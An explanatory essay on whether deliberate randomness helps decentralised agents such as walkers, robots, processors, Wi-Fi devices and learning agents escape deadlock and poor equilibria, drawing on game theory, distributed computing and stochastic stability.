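# Does deliberate randomness help decentralised agents escape bad coordination?

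## How do decentralised agents get stuck, and what kinds of randomness can be added?

Pedestrians passing on a pavement and robots crossing the same warehouse floor have to coordinate with nobody in charge, each acting on what it can sense nearby. A decentralised protocol is a rule that every agent runs on its own local information, with no central controller. Such rules are simple and often robust, but they can leave a whole group in a bad state that none of its members intended. One proposed remedy, found in game theory, distributed computing, physics and robotics, is to make the agents behave partly at random. Ants provide a natural model for this. *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior in Ants, Physical Systems* (2025) notes that individual ants act in a seemingly random way while the colony forages and moves nest successfully. Whether deliberate randomness helps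 depends a good deal on the kind of bad state the group is stuck in and the kind of randomness added.

### Agents, payoffs and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an agent as an entity with preferences. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves those preferences. Game theory studies cases in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

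Suppose two rescue teams each choose a radio. The old model reaches the base station and is worth 3 to a team whatever the other team carries. The new model works only with another new one, so it is worth 5 to each team if both choose it and nothing otherwise. In the table, each cell gives team 1's payoff and then team 2's.

| | Team 2: new radio | Team 2: old radio |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1: new radio | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
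| Team 1: old radio | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best reply is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. The best reply to a new radio is a new radio, which gives 5 rather than 3, and the best reply to an old radio is an old radio, which gives 3 rather than 0. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. This game has two equilibria in which neither team chooses at random, one where both choose new radios and one where both choose old radios. Both teams prefer the one with new radios, which makes it the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

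A group can also do badly without being stuck in the sense used here, because the outcome its members prefer would not last. The Stanford entry retells a story from Plato about soldiers at the battle of Delium. Each soldier reasons that he is better off running away whether or not the line holds, so they all run, although each would prefer that all stand and fight. Standing firm is not an equilibrium, because a soldier who stayed by chance would still have reason to run a moment later. Random behaviour therefore brings the army no lasting improvement. Randomness is more promising where a better pattern exists that would hold once the group reached it.

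### Four ways of being stuck

Two people meet in a corridor and both step towards the window, then both step towards the wall. This is a symmetric deadlock, a standstill that arises because identical agents in identical situations make the same choice. Programmers use *deadlock* to mean that everyone is waiting, and would call this a livelock, in which the parties are too busy responding to each other to get anywhere. The Java programming tutorial *Trail* explains livelock with the same example. Siebinga (2024), in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, reproduced this sidestepping in a simulation of two walkers who start in the middle of a pavement and tolerate the same risk of collision. It seems to be uncommon among real people. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, had 45 pairs walk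 at each other 40 times, and saw so little mutual hesitation that they had to run further trials in which a display showed the walkers which way to go.

The corridor standstill is not an equilibrium. If either walker had stayed put while the other stepped aside, both would have passed. What keeps them there is that both correct the error at the same moment and in the same way. Anything that makes identical agents act differently, which is what symmetry breaking means, will therefore end it. If each walker picks a side by tossing a coin, they fail to separate half the time, and the chance that they are still blocked after five attempts is 1 in 32. (For some problems, identical agents with a deterministic rule have no way out at all.)

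The rescue teams with two old radios, by contrast, are in a suboptimal equilibrium, one that is worse for the group than another pattern it could reach. No team is making a mistake. In a large population of teams that meet at random, a team gains by switching only once more than three fifths of the others carry the new model, so a few stray adopters gain almost nothing and switch back. Random deviations can carry the population across this threshold, but only if many of them happen close together, and the population is not guaranteed to stay on the better side. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that continual random deviations drastically narrow the set of equilibria in which a population can settle in the long run, but the equilibrium that remains need not be the one with the highest payoff.

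A local optimum of a shared cost is easiest to see in network colouring. Each agent sits at a node of a network and picks a colour, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours share one. This is an anti-coordination game, because neighbours do well by choosing differently. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) put people into networks of 20 nodes with three colours, showed them only their neighbours' choices, and paid them according to how long the whole group took. After 105 seconds of one game, every player had one of the colours least common among their neighbours, so nobody could reduce their own conflicts by changing alone, but a conflict remained.

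Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, found the smallest network in which agents using two colours can get stuck. It has six nodes in the shape of a bowtie, with two central agents joined to each other and each linked to two outer agents of its own. Suppose both central agents are green and the four outer ones are orange. The central agents conflict because they share a colour. If one turned orange, it would resolve that conflict but create two new ones with its outer neighbours, so an agent that minimises its own conflicts stays green forever. Jones and colleagues worked through every starting colouring and every order of moves, and the group ended in this gridlock in 29 of 120 cases, about 24 per cent.

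The gridlock is an equilibrium, as it was with the old radios. When an agent changes colour, its own conflicts and the group's total change by the same number, so if no single change lowers the total, no agent gains by changing. Games like this, in which one common function gives the gain from every agent's change of action, are called potential games. But the way out is much shorter than it is for the radios, because one wrong move by one central agent is enough, provided its two outer neighbours adjust before it changes back.

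Finally, agents can jam physically. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025) simulated robots that head straight for their goals and stop whenever another robot enters a 120-degree cone in front of them. Without randomness, the robots collect in small clusters and stay there. Standing still is not the best reply for a robot at the edge of a cluster, since it could often turn and drive round, but its rule contains no instruction to turn away from the goal.

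Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define deadlock as an equilibrium of the system's dynamics. The robots stop short of their goals because the part of the controller that prevents collisions cuts the speed commanded by the goal-seeking part to zero. "Equilibrium" here means only that the robots have stopped moving, and an agent might still do better by acting differently. They also prove that two robots that meet head-on, on the line through both their goals, always deadlock, no matter how much harder one pushes than the other. To escape, the robots need to move sideways, so breaking the symmetry with a difference in drive along the line is not enough.

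### Kinds of injected noise

Injected noise is randomness that a designer deliberately puts into an agent's rule. It differs from sensor error, though the two can look alike from outside. Siebinga's walkers plan deterministically, and each picks the best path that keeps the perceived risk below a threshold. But they misjudge each other's speed and heading slightly and need about half a second to notice a change, so their encounters differ from run to run even though neither walker decides anything at random. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in real robots, which were programmed to stop 20 centimetres from a neighbour but stopped at about 16 because of lag in the system.

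Noise counts as injected if it is added on purpose, wherever it enters the agent's rule. For example, an agent can deliberately look at a random sample of its peers, which *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism* lists as an alternative to adding noise to the action itself. Accidental noise can't be relied on to free stuck agents. Grover and colleagues ran their deterministic controller on three physical robots, which locked up despite any physical imperfections and stayed stuck until somebody intervened by hand.

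The most obvious thing to randomise is the action. Shirado and Christakis placed software agents among their human players, and some of these agents picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time, whatever their neighbours were doing. Liu and colleagues randomise a robot's direction by drawing its heading at each step from a bell curve centred on the direction of its goal. They also randomise the length of each step, which makes the timing of the next turn random. Random tie-breaking is a weaker method, in which an agent follows its rule and chooses at random only between equally good options. The basic rule that Jones and colleagues study breaks ties this way, but this doesn't help in the bowtie, because each central agent has three neighbours and so never faces a tie between the two colours.

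Noise can also be constant, with the same strength at all times, or conditional, coming on only when an agent is blocked or in conflict. In the conditional version of the robots' rule, a robot drives straight at its goal until it detects a neighbour, then picks its next heading at random from the full circle. Jones and colleagues test a stricter variant for colouring, in which an agent in conflict may act randomly only if none of its neighbours has changed colour recently.

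Decreasing noise fades on a schedule, as in simulated annealing, a search method that accepts many bad moves early on and few later. Jones and colleagues hold that agents with only local information cannot follow such a schedule, because they have no access to a global quantity like temperature. That seems too strong, since an agent with a clock can reduce its own noise over time. But it cannot tell from its own neighbourhood whether the rest of the group has finished, so it may reduce the noise too early.

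All the agents may be noisy, or only a few. Shirado and Christakis used three noisy agents in a network of 20. The number needed depends on when the noise acts, as the bowtie shows. Suppose each of its six agents has an even chance of being noisy. With constant noise, any of them can break the gridlock, since an outer agent that changes colour prompts its central neighbour to change too. With conditional noise, only the two central agents can break it, because the outer four see no conflict and so never act randomly. The probability of permanent gridlock is then about 0.4 per cent under constant noise and 6 per cent under conditional noise, by the formulas of Jones and colleagues.

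The random draws can be private or shared. With private randomness, each agent tosses its own coin, which the others do not see. With shared randomness, several agents see the same random signal and can all condition their actions on it. Private coins make identical agents behave differently, which a shared coin does not do on its own. If two identical radios must find separate channels and both read "heads, take channel one", they still collide. But a shared coin lets distant agents vary their actions together, which private coins cannot do.

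Balliu and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Shared Randomness Helps with Local Distributed Problems* (2024). On a square grid of *n* nodes that communicate only with their neighbours, every node in a row has to output the same bit. If there is no time for a message to cross the row, the outputs at its two ends are independent. They agree reliably only when both ends are almost certain to give the same predetermined bit, which leaves the coins with almost no effect. Predetermined answers fail in the full problem, so with private coins the number of rounds needed for a reliable solution grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems* (2025) reports that a shared coin gives an exponential improvement. It adds that the comparison assumes whoever sets the inputs does not know the shared signal, though in practice a public signal may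 be known beforehand.

### Measures of success, and what to compare with

Researchers score these systems in several ways that do not always agree. Time to solution suits a task with an end, such as a colouring. Because some runs never finish, researchers also report the share of runs solved, which depends on the limit the experimenter sets. Shirado and Christakis allowed five minutes, in which 20 of 30 all-human groups succeeded; Jones and colleagues allowed 10,000 rounds of updates. Jones and colleagues warn that unsolved runs can badly skew an average time. They also count colour changes, a rough measure of the group's effort. Throughput suits work that never ends, and for the robots it is the number of goals the whole team reaches per second. In games with a payoff table, the measure is group payoff, the sum of what the agents earn.

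Noise has a drawback in all of these cases. A robot whose heading varies randomly can escape jams but takes a longer route. Liu and colleagues calculate that, for short steps, the path grows by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the headings in radians. At σ = 0.75, or about 43 degrees, every trip is about a third longer, even when no other robot is in the way.

We learn little from a finding that randomness helped a group unless we also know which deterministic rule it outperformed and what drawbacks it had. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, robots with too little noise for their number jam and reach almost no goals, so constant noise seems to solve the problem. But robots with constant noise reach only about half as many goals as robots with conditional noise, which themselves reach about 30 per cent of the maximum for a central planner that knows every robot's route.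 Per second of computing time, however, conditional noise reaches 80 times as many goals as the planner. In Siebinga's simulations of a corridor, walkers blocked each other less often when both expected people to pass on the same side, a custom that requires neither randomness nor a planner.

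## When can identical agents not coordinate without randomness?

No fixed rule can put two identical radios on separate channels if they start in the same state and see the same things. The rule "take channel one" puts both on channel one, and "change channel after a clash" moves both to channel two. Two identical walkers meeting in a corridor can avoid each other without randomness by both passing on the right, because their right-hand sides are on opposite sides of the corridor.

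### Why identical agents stay identical

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processors cannot elect a leader in some networks. In a successful election, exactly one processor declares itself leader and all the others declare that they are not. Election is a standard test problem because a leader can then assign each of the others a different job.

Suppose the processors form a ring, have no names, run the same program and act in step. The argument then goes as follows.

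1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. What a processor sends depends only on its state, so they all send the same messages.
3. Each processor therefore receives the same messages as every other.
4. A processor's next state depends only on its present state and what it has received, so they all enter the same next state.
5. Steps 2 to 4 apply again in every later round. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all of them do so in the same round.

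The result holds even when the agents are not all alike. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) states it for any network in which each processor has a counterpart that runs the same code and whose neighbours are counterparts of its own neighbours. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell Angluin's example of a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state. Neighbours may differ, but if one processor declares itself leader, the opposite one does too, so the program either elects two leaders or never finishes.

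The argument fails when the agents' positions differ. In a line of three processors, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one, so the rule "lead if you have two neighbours" elects a leader without randomness. The argument can also fail by luck if some processors happen to run faster than others, because the theorem covers only processors that act in step. But a designer who wants a guarantee can't rely on lucky timing, as Grover and colleagues' locked robots show.

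### Separating by coin toss

Game theorists and machine-learning researchers call the smallest case the XOR game. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Identical deterministic agents score 0 however often they play. If each tosses a fair coin, like the walkers in the corridor, they fail in all of the first *t* rounds with probability 2^−t and need two rounds on average to succeed. A biased coin would be worse, because agents that choose A with probability *p* differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2.

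Blind draws become much less effective as the group grows. When *n* agents must take *n* different options, only *n*! of the n^n equally likely combinations of choices have no clash.

| Agents and options | Chance that one draw succeeds | Average number of rounds if everybody redraws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 2,756 |

Most of this waiting is avoidable. After a failed draw, many agents usually have an option to themselves, and a full redraw makes them give it up. If those agents instead keep their options, and the agents that clashed redraw from the option they clashed on and any empty ones, three agents need about 2.6 rounds on average instead of 4.5.

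Itai and Rodeh elect a leader in a ring by narrowing down the contenders in a similar way. In each phase, if *a* processors are still in contention, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Each candidate sends a token round the ring, and every processor counts the tokens that pass. A lone candidate becomes leader. If there are several candidates, only they stay in contention, and if there are none, the same processors try again. With two processors this is the coin toss of the XOR game and takes two phases on average. The average rises only slightly with more processors, levelling off at about 2.44 phases, though each phase takes longer in a larger ring because the tokens travel further.

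The processors must know the size of the ring for this to work. Otherwise a processor cannot distinguish a short ring from a stretch of a very long one. A long enough ring will probably contain two distant stretches whose random draws happen to match, and each will elect its own leader. Chalopin and Godard (2026), in *Leveraging Structural Knowledge for Solving Election in Anonymous Networks with Shared Randomness*, call it a misconception that randomness is always enough to break symmetry. They prove that agents who know the exact size of their network can elect a leader without error, provided at least one of them has its own random source. If the agents know only an upper limit on the size, in general they can do no better than an algorithm that always stops but is sometimes wrong. If they know nothing about the network, they may be unable to tell that the election is over.

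A single coin shared by everybody does not separate identical agents, but several coins, each shared by one group, may. When every agent has a link to every other, Chalopin and Godard's condition is that the group sizes have no common divisor greater than 1. Five agents in groups of two and three meet this condition, but six agents in groups of two and four do not. The network of six may consist of two matching halves, each with one agent from the smaller group and two from the larger, and whatever happens in one half also happens in the other.

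### The dining philosophers

Sometimes agents have to take turns rather than choose different options. In a puzzle devised by Edsger Dijkstra, philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs the chopsticks on both sides, but can pick up only one at a time and cannot take one that a neighbour is holding. If they all pick up the left chopstick and wait for the right one, they wait forever. The puzzle represents the many situations in computing where programs need several shared resources at once, and researchers have since given it to groups of language models.

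Lehmann and Rabin's *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981) proves that no deterministic rule can prevent such a standstill if all the philosophers follow it, start in the same state, and have no central coordinator or shared memory. Suppose they take turns round the table, each performing one small action. Because they start the round in the same state, they all reach for a chopstick on the same side, so no two touch the same one and they all end the round in the same state. If one were eating, all would be, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick.

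Philosophers who put the first chopstick down when the second is missing may still never eat, because they may all lift and lower their left chopsticks together, like the two people sidestepping in the corridor. Lehmann and Rabin add a coin toss. A hungry philosopher chooses left or right with equal probability, waits for the chopstick on that side and lifts it. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again.

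To see why this works, suppose somebody is hungry but nobody ever eats again. Lehmann and Rabin show that everybody then keeps picking up chopsticks, and so keeps drawing. With five philosophers, the chance that all the draws in one set point the same way is only 1 in 16. Otherwise, at least one philosopher who drew left has a right-hand neighbour who drew right. Each of the two reaches first for the chopstick farther from the other, which leaves the one between them free for whoever is ready first. From such a position, the chance that one of them eats within two more draws is at least one half. Positions like this keep coming up, and the chance that the philosophers miss *k* separate opportunities is at most 2^−k, which approaches 0 as *k* grows. A permanent standstill therefore has probability 0, even if an adversary decides who moves when and knows every past draw but no future ones.

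This guarantees that somebody will eat, but not that any particular philosopher will. An adversary can order the moves so that, with probability 1, all but one of the philosophers starve. Lehmann and Rabin fix this with a "courteous" version, in which each philosopher signals hunger to both neighbours and each pair of neighbours records which of them ate last. If a philosopher ate more recently than a hungry neighbour, he leaves their shared chopstick alone. Every hungry philosopher then eventually eats, with probability 1.

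"Eventually" also sets no time limit. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM (a program that checks the behaviour of random systems), cites a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for a chance to act, the probability that somebody eats within 13 units is at least 1/8. Applying this bound repeatedly gives an average wait of at most 104 units until the next meal. The result also depends on the round table. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) show that both of Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms can fail when philosophers and chopsticks are connected in other ways, and propose giving the chopsticks random priorities instead.

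### Random waiting in Wi-Fi

If two Wi-Fi devices transmit at once, both messages are lost, and if both then wait for the same length of time, they collide again. The standard remedy is random backoff, which early Ethernet also used when several machines shared one cable. *A High Efficiency MAC Protocol for WLANs* (Sanabria-Russo, Barcelo and colleagues, 2014) describes the Wi-Fi version. A device draws a whole number from 0 to 15 and waits for that many empty time slots before it transmits. After each collision it doubles the range, first to 0 to 31, then to 0 to 63, and so on up to a maximum of 511. Two devices that start counting together collide with probability 1/16 on the first draw and 1/32 on the second. Doubling the range makes sense because a device doesn't know how many others are competing, and repeated collisions suggest that there are many.

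After a success, however, the device returns to the smallest range and draws again. Even devices that have just found a good arrangement soon abandon it, so collisions never stop. Sanabria-Russo and colleagues change only this part of the rule. A device still draws at random after a collision, but after a success it waits exactly seven slots, so it transmits in every eighth slot. Two devices that have succeeded in different slots then keep transmitting in different slots, and up to eight devices can settle into a collision-free schedule without anyone assigning the slots.

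Fang, Malone and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralised Learning MACs for Collision-free Access in WLANs*, simulated several rules of this type with a cycle of 16 slots. By avoiding collisions, these rules carried up to almost 30 per cent more data than standard random backoff. Sanabria-Russo and colleagues tested an extended version of their own rule on 25 real devices and measured higher throughput and fewer lost messages than with random backoff. But losses rose as they added devices, and they attributed this to unidentified factors that disturbed the timetable.

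It is difficult to decide when a device should start drawing again. In the simplest variant, a device gives up its slot after a single failed transmission. When Fang and colleagues added random transmission errors, these devices kept leaving good slots, and their throughput could fall below that of ordinary random backoff. The simplest variant also took about 10 seconds to settle when 90 per cent of the slots were in demand. Under Fang and colleagues' own rule, a settled device returns to its slot with probability 0.95 after one failure. This rule settled in about 0.1 seconds and handled errors better. No rule can avoid collisions when there are more devices than slots, but this one still outperformed random backoff until about 20 devices were competing for 16 slots.

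All these variants use conditional noise. They outperform standard Wi-Fi because they use less randomness, but the devices still need some to find separate slots.

### Announcing the draw before acting

Coin tosses waste time in the XOR game because the agents discover a clash only after they have acted. If they can communicate, they don't need a shared coin to avoid this. Before acting, each can independently pick a random number and announce it, and the agent with the higher number takes option A.

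Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, calculate how often identical agents can use random bits to rank themselves. If *n* agents each draw *k* random bits, they obtain a complete ranking unless two of them draw the same string. With ten agents and 20 bits each, such a match occurs about once in 23,000 attempts, whereas ten agents that choose blindly among ten options fail to pick ten different ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

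Patil and colleagues built this ranking into Diamond Attention, a neural network for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Such agents commonly each run a copy of the same network. At each step, every agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. Each agent's network then hides every agent with a lower number than its own. The top-ranked agent therefore sees only the tasks, while the lowest-ranked agent can also take every other agent into account, so identical networks can learn to act differently.

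In the XOR game, agents trained with Diamond Attention succeeded every time. Patil and colleagues report that deterministic baselines level off near 0.5, but their detailed results show that the baselines reached 0.5 only when agents picked actions at random in proportion to their ratings, which amounts to tossing coins. When the baseline agents always took the action they rated highest, they scored 0. So private randomness accounts for the rise from 0 to 0.5, and announcing the draws before acting accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 1.0. With three agents and three options, the baselines reached 0.22, the same as choosing blindly at random, and Diamond Attention again reached 1.0.

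However, the agents did not learn a general method of taking turns. Patil and colleagues trained two agents on a game with three options, then tested the same network with three agents. It failed every time, which is worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that a network trained only in pairs has no chance to learn what to do with a third rank. Training with five agents did not work at all. Random choices earn a reward less than 4 per cent of the time, so the agents had too few successes to learn from.

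Patil and colleagues also tested the method in a simplified version of the StarCraft battle game, training agents on one map and testing them on a larger one with more units. Diamond Attention won 49.7 per cent of battles on the new map. When they replaced the random ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the agents won none. They conclude that the structure of the random ranking helps, rather than noise as such. That seems right for dropout, but the dropout agents had won every battle on the training map, where Diamond Attention won only 83 per cent. The dropout agents could evidently coordinate, but they could not transfer that coordination to the new map. The comparison also lacks a version of Diamond Attention with a fixed ranking, so it does not establish that the ranking has to be random.

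### Is randomness really necessary?

The result for one rival method in the same study suggests that randomness often isn't necessary. The Multi-Agent Transformer, whose agents choose in a fixed order and see all earlier choices, also scored 1.0 in the XOR game. Patil and colleagues do not claim to coordinate better than such methods when the order is supplied from outside. They object that identical agents with nobody in charge would first have to agree on an order, which is the same coordination problem they started with.

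That is true of identical agents, but designers can usually make agents differ. Itai and Rodeh point out that if processors have unique numbers, the one with the highest number can lead. Similarly, the two radios can take channels in the order of their serial numbers. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's lists several non-random remedies for the dining philosophers, including a waiter, an extra seat left empty, and different rules for different philosophers. If just one philosopher always reaches for the right chopstick first and all the others for the left, they can never all be holding one chopstick and waiting for another. A traffic light also coordinates drivers without randomness, by imposing an order from outside.

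Identical agents can also coordinate without randomness when their surroundings differ. Patil and colleagues tested Diamond Attention on a foraging task where food kept reappearing at random places, and it did about as well without its random ranking as with it. The agents were in different positions and saw different things, so identical networks already gave them different actions. Chalopin and Godard prove the corresponding result for leader election, that when the network connecting the agents is already asymmetric, random algorithms can solve only the problems that deterministic ones can.

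Sometimes an algorithm needs no random draws because the system that runs it breaks the symmetry. Francez and Rodeh's solution to the dining philosophers problem uses no random draws, which seems to contradict Lehmann and Rabin's theorem. But it relies on a programming language whose instructions let two processes agree to communicate. Lehmann and Rabin show that no symmetric system without a central controller can carry out those instructions deterministically, so such a system would need randomness to run the solution.

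There are still reasons to design for agents without names. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* notes that it is unclear how to assign unique names without a central authority, and that names can be lost or corrupted, though the paper does not claim to be practically useful. Lehmann and Rabin were considering very large groups of agents too simple to remember a number of their own. Agents with more memory could draw a long random number when first switched on and keep it as a name, after which they would need no more randomness.

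Even unique names do not always settle who should do what. Every Wi-Fi device has its own hardware address, so in principle the devices in a room could take slots in the order of their addresses. Unlike a random draw, this would require each device to know which others wanted to transmit at that moment, and finding out would use up some of the airtime they are trying to share.

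## Which equilibrium does random deviation lead to?

A cluster of random deviations could move the rescue teams off their old radios, but it could also move them out of a good equilibrium. In the long run, such a group spends most of its time in whichever equilibrium is harder to leave by accident.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the theory of stochastic stability in 1990. In 1993 Young and, separately, Mailath and colleagues applied it to populations playing coordination games. In these models an agent normally plays a best reply to what the others did last, but deviates with a small probability ε. Without deviations, a group that reaches an equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers their own action stays there forever, so its starting point decides the outcome. Deviations let the group move from any state to any other, and the long-run share of time it spends in each state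 doesn't depend on where it started. A state is stochastically stable if this share stays above zero as ε shrinks towards zero.

### A stag hunt with ten agents

Suppose each of ten agents hunts either stag or hare, and plays the same action against all nine others. In each pairing, an agent that hunts stag gets 4 if its partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 3. Each agent gets 36 per round if everybody hunts stag and 27 if everybody hunts hare. Both patterns are equilibria, and all-stag is the payoff-dominant one.

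An agent that sees *k* of the others hunting stag compares 4*k* with 27, so it hunts stag only if *k* is at least seven. Suppose all ten agents choose at once in each round, based on what the others did in the round before. If all ten are hunting stag and two switch to hare by chance, the other eight each still see seven other stag hunters, and everybody hunts stag in the next round. If three switch, the other seven each see only six other stag hunters and switch to hare, while the three see seven and switch back to stag. Only those three are then hunting stag, so all ten agents hunt hare in the following round.

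Returning from all-hare to stag hunting is much harder because eight agents must deviate together. If only seven do, each sees just six other stag hunters and gives up.

When ε is small, the group leaves all-stag with a probability of about 120ε³ per round, because there are 120 ways to pick three agents out of ten. It leaves all-hare with a probability of about 45ε⁸. Over a long enough period, it spends about 2.7/ε⁵ times as long in all-hare as in all-stag, or about 27 billion times as long when ε is 1 per cent. All-hare is the only stochastically stable state, so a group that starts in all-stag would do better without noise, although it may take a very long time to move to all-hare.

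If the hare payoff is lowered to 1, an agent prefers stag as soon as three others hunt it, since 12 is more than 9. The two counts are now reversed, with three deviations enough to move the group from all-hare to all-stag and eight needed to move it back, so all-stag is stochastically stable.

In both versions, every agent did best when all hunted stag. The versions differed in how sure an agent had to be of the others before it would hunt stag. If a partner is equally likely to do either, stag yields 2 on average, compared with 3 for hare in the first version and 1 in the second. Hare is therefore the risk-dominant choice in the first version and stag in the second. Mailath and colleagues proved that in symmetric games with two actions and two equilibria like these, a large population settles in the risk-dominant one.

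The rescue teams fail this test because, with a partner who is equally likely to carry either radio, a new radio is worth 2.5 and an old one 3. Constant noise would therefore tend to keep a large population of teams on old radios. If old radios, like new ones, were useless with a mismatched partner, noise would instead favour new radios. Mailath and colleagues single out this case, in which both actions have the same worst possible payoff, as one where the population settles in the better equilibrium.

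Games with more than two equilibria require more calculation, because the route between two of them that takes the fewest deviations may pass through a third. For each equilibrium, Young's method finds the set of routes leading to it from all the others that takes the fewest deviations in total. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

### If contented agents deviate less

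All this assumes that agents deviate equally often in every situation. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) argued that this assumption fits poorly with the usual explanation of deviations as experiments. Agents have little reason to experiment when they all earn the highest payoff in the game, but good reason to when they are in a worse equilibrium.

They illustrate the consequences with a game in which two agents earn 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the agent who chose action 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. In a large population, action 2 is the best reply once about two fifths of the agents have chosen it. Two fifths of the agents must therefore deviate to leave the good equilibrium, where everyone chooses action 1, and three fifths must deviate to leave the bad one, where everyone chooses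 action 2. Uniform noise therefore leads to the bad equilibrium. Now suppose the deviation rate is ε near the bad equilibrium and ε^α near the good one, with α greater than 1. In a population of *N*, the probability of leaving the good equilibrium is then of the order of ε^(0.4*N*α), and the probability of leaving the bad one is of the order of ε^(0.6*N*). If α is greater than 3/2, the good equilibrium is harder to leave, so random deviation leads to it instead.

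Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, for any long-run outcome possible without noise, some choice of small deviation rates that vary with the state leads to a long-run outcome arbitrarily close to it. In particular, noise can favour any equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers its own action. Predicting which equilibrium agents will reach therefore requires specifying how their deviation rates vary with the state.

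However, deviation rates have to differ greatly between states to change which states are stochastically stable. Making deviations two or ten times as common in some states is not enough, because a fixed factor matters less as ε shrinks. For the ten stag hunters, with a payoff of 3 for hare and a deviation rate of 1 per cent near all-hare, agents near all-stag would have to deviate less than about once in 300,000 choices for the group to spend most of its time at all-stag.

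### Which kinds of noise give the same answer?

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, asked which kinds of noise preserve the original prediction. In his model, the odds that an agent picks one action over another depend on the difference between their payoffs. The noise is symmetric if an agent is as likely to give up a gain of 2 by wrongly choosing A as by wrongly choosing B, and likewise for a gain of any other size. With symmetric noise, a sufficiently large population settles in the risk-dominant equilibrium of any two-action coordination game. For any asymmetric noise, there is some coordination game in which the population settles in the other equilibrium.

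This rules out Bergin and Lipman's example by assumption but does not refute them, since an agent in Blume's model responds to what it would lose by deviating and ignores how well it is doing overall. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why agents deviate. An agent's satisfaction has little to do with whether it deviates by accident, but it does affect whether it experiments deliberately.

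Even among rules that respond only to payoff differences, the agreement has limits. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) compares rules by how quickly a mistake becomes rarer as the payoff lost by making it grows. Under the simplest rule, every mistake is equally likely. Under another, the probability of a mistake that loses *d* falls roughly as e^(−d/η), where η is the noise level. Under a third, based on errors that follow a bell curve, the exponent grows with the square of *d*. All of these rules favour the risk-dominant equilibrium when agents meet at random or play everybody, as the stag hunters do.

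The two assumptions about mistakes can lead to different equilibria when payoffs depend in a more complicated way on how many agents use each action. Suppose a new technical standard has a payoff 1 higher than the old one when at least 40 per cent of agents use it, and 3 lower when fewer do. If all mistakes are equally likely, the new standard prevails because 60 per cent of agents must switch by mistake to overturn it, compared with 40 per cent for the old one. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, the outcome depends instead on the total loss along the way. Leaving the old standard means a loss of 3 for 40 per cent of agents, or 1.2 per head of population, while leaving the new one means a loss of 1 for 60 per cent, or 0.6, so the old standard prevails. Sandholm proves that an equilibrium is selected under either assumption regardless of such differences only if its action passes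 a stricter test than risk dominance. For every size of payoff advantage, the action must lead by at least that much in more states than its rival does.

Other economists tried to derive the error pattern instead of assuming it. In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, Van Damme and Weibull (2002) let agents reduce their mistakes through effort. As the effort required becomes very small, mistakes become rare at the same rate everywhere, which again favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes more from the assumption that agents consider only what a mistake would lose them than from the effort required to avoid mistakes.

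Bilancini and Boncinelli (2016), in *The Evolution of Conventions under Condition-Dependent Mistakes*, took up Bergin and Lipman's suggestion. Their agents play a stag hunt in pairs and make fewer mistakes the more they earned in the previous round. This protects the better equilibrium if pairs mostly stay together. If pairs break up more often, the population settles in the risk-dominant equilibrium. If they break up very often, it settles on the safe action, the one whose worst payoff is higher, even when that action is not risk-dominant.

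The reason is that mistakes spread. A stag hunter whose partner deviates earns little, becomes more likely to make a mistake, and may then let down somebody else. A hare hunter whose partner deviates loses much less, so the mistake tends not to spread. Low error rates among contented agents protect a good equilibrium only if one agent's mistake does not make many others discontented.

Experiments suggest that people mix several of these rules and that some of their deviations are intentional. Newton (2018) shows in *Building Stable Conventions* that such mixing need not change the predicted equilibrium. Roughly, he calls a rule asymmetric towards action A if agents switch to A at least as readily as they would switch to B if the two actions' roles were reversed, and if extra support for A does not make them less willing to switch to it. If every agent follows some rule of this kind, everybody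 choosing A is stochastically stable, even when agents follow different rules or change rules over time.

### Choosing the noise on purpose

Bergin and Lipman objected that the convention the theory predicts depends on which mistakes people make, so an economist has to find out what those mistakes are. The designer of a decentralised protocol writes the rule, so they can choose the agents' mistakes and use this dependence to influence which equilibrium is reached.

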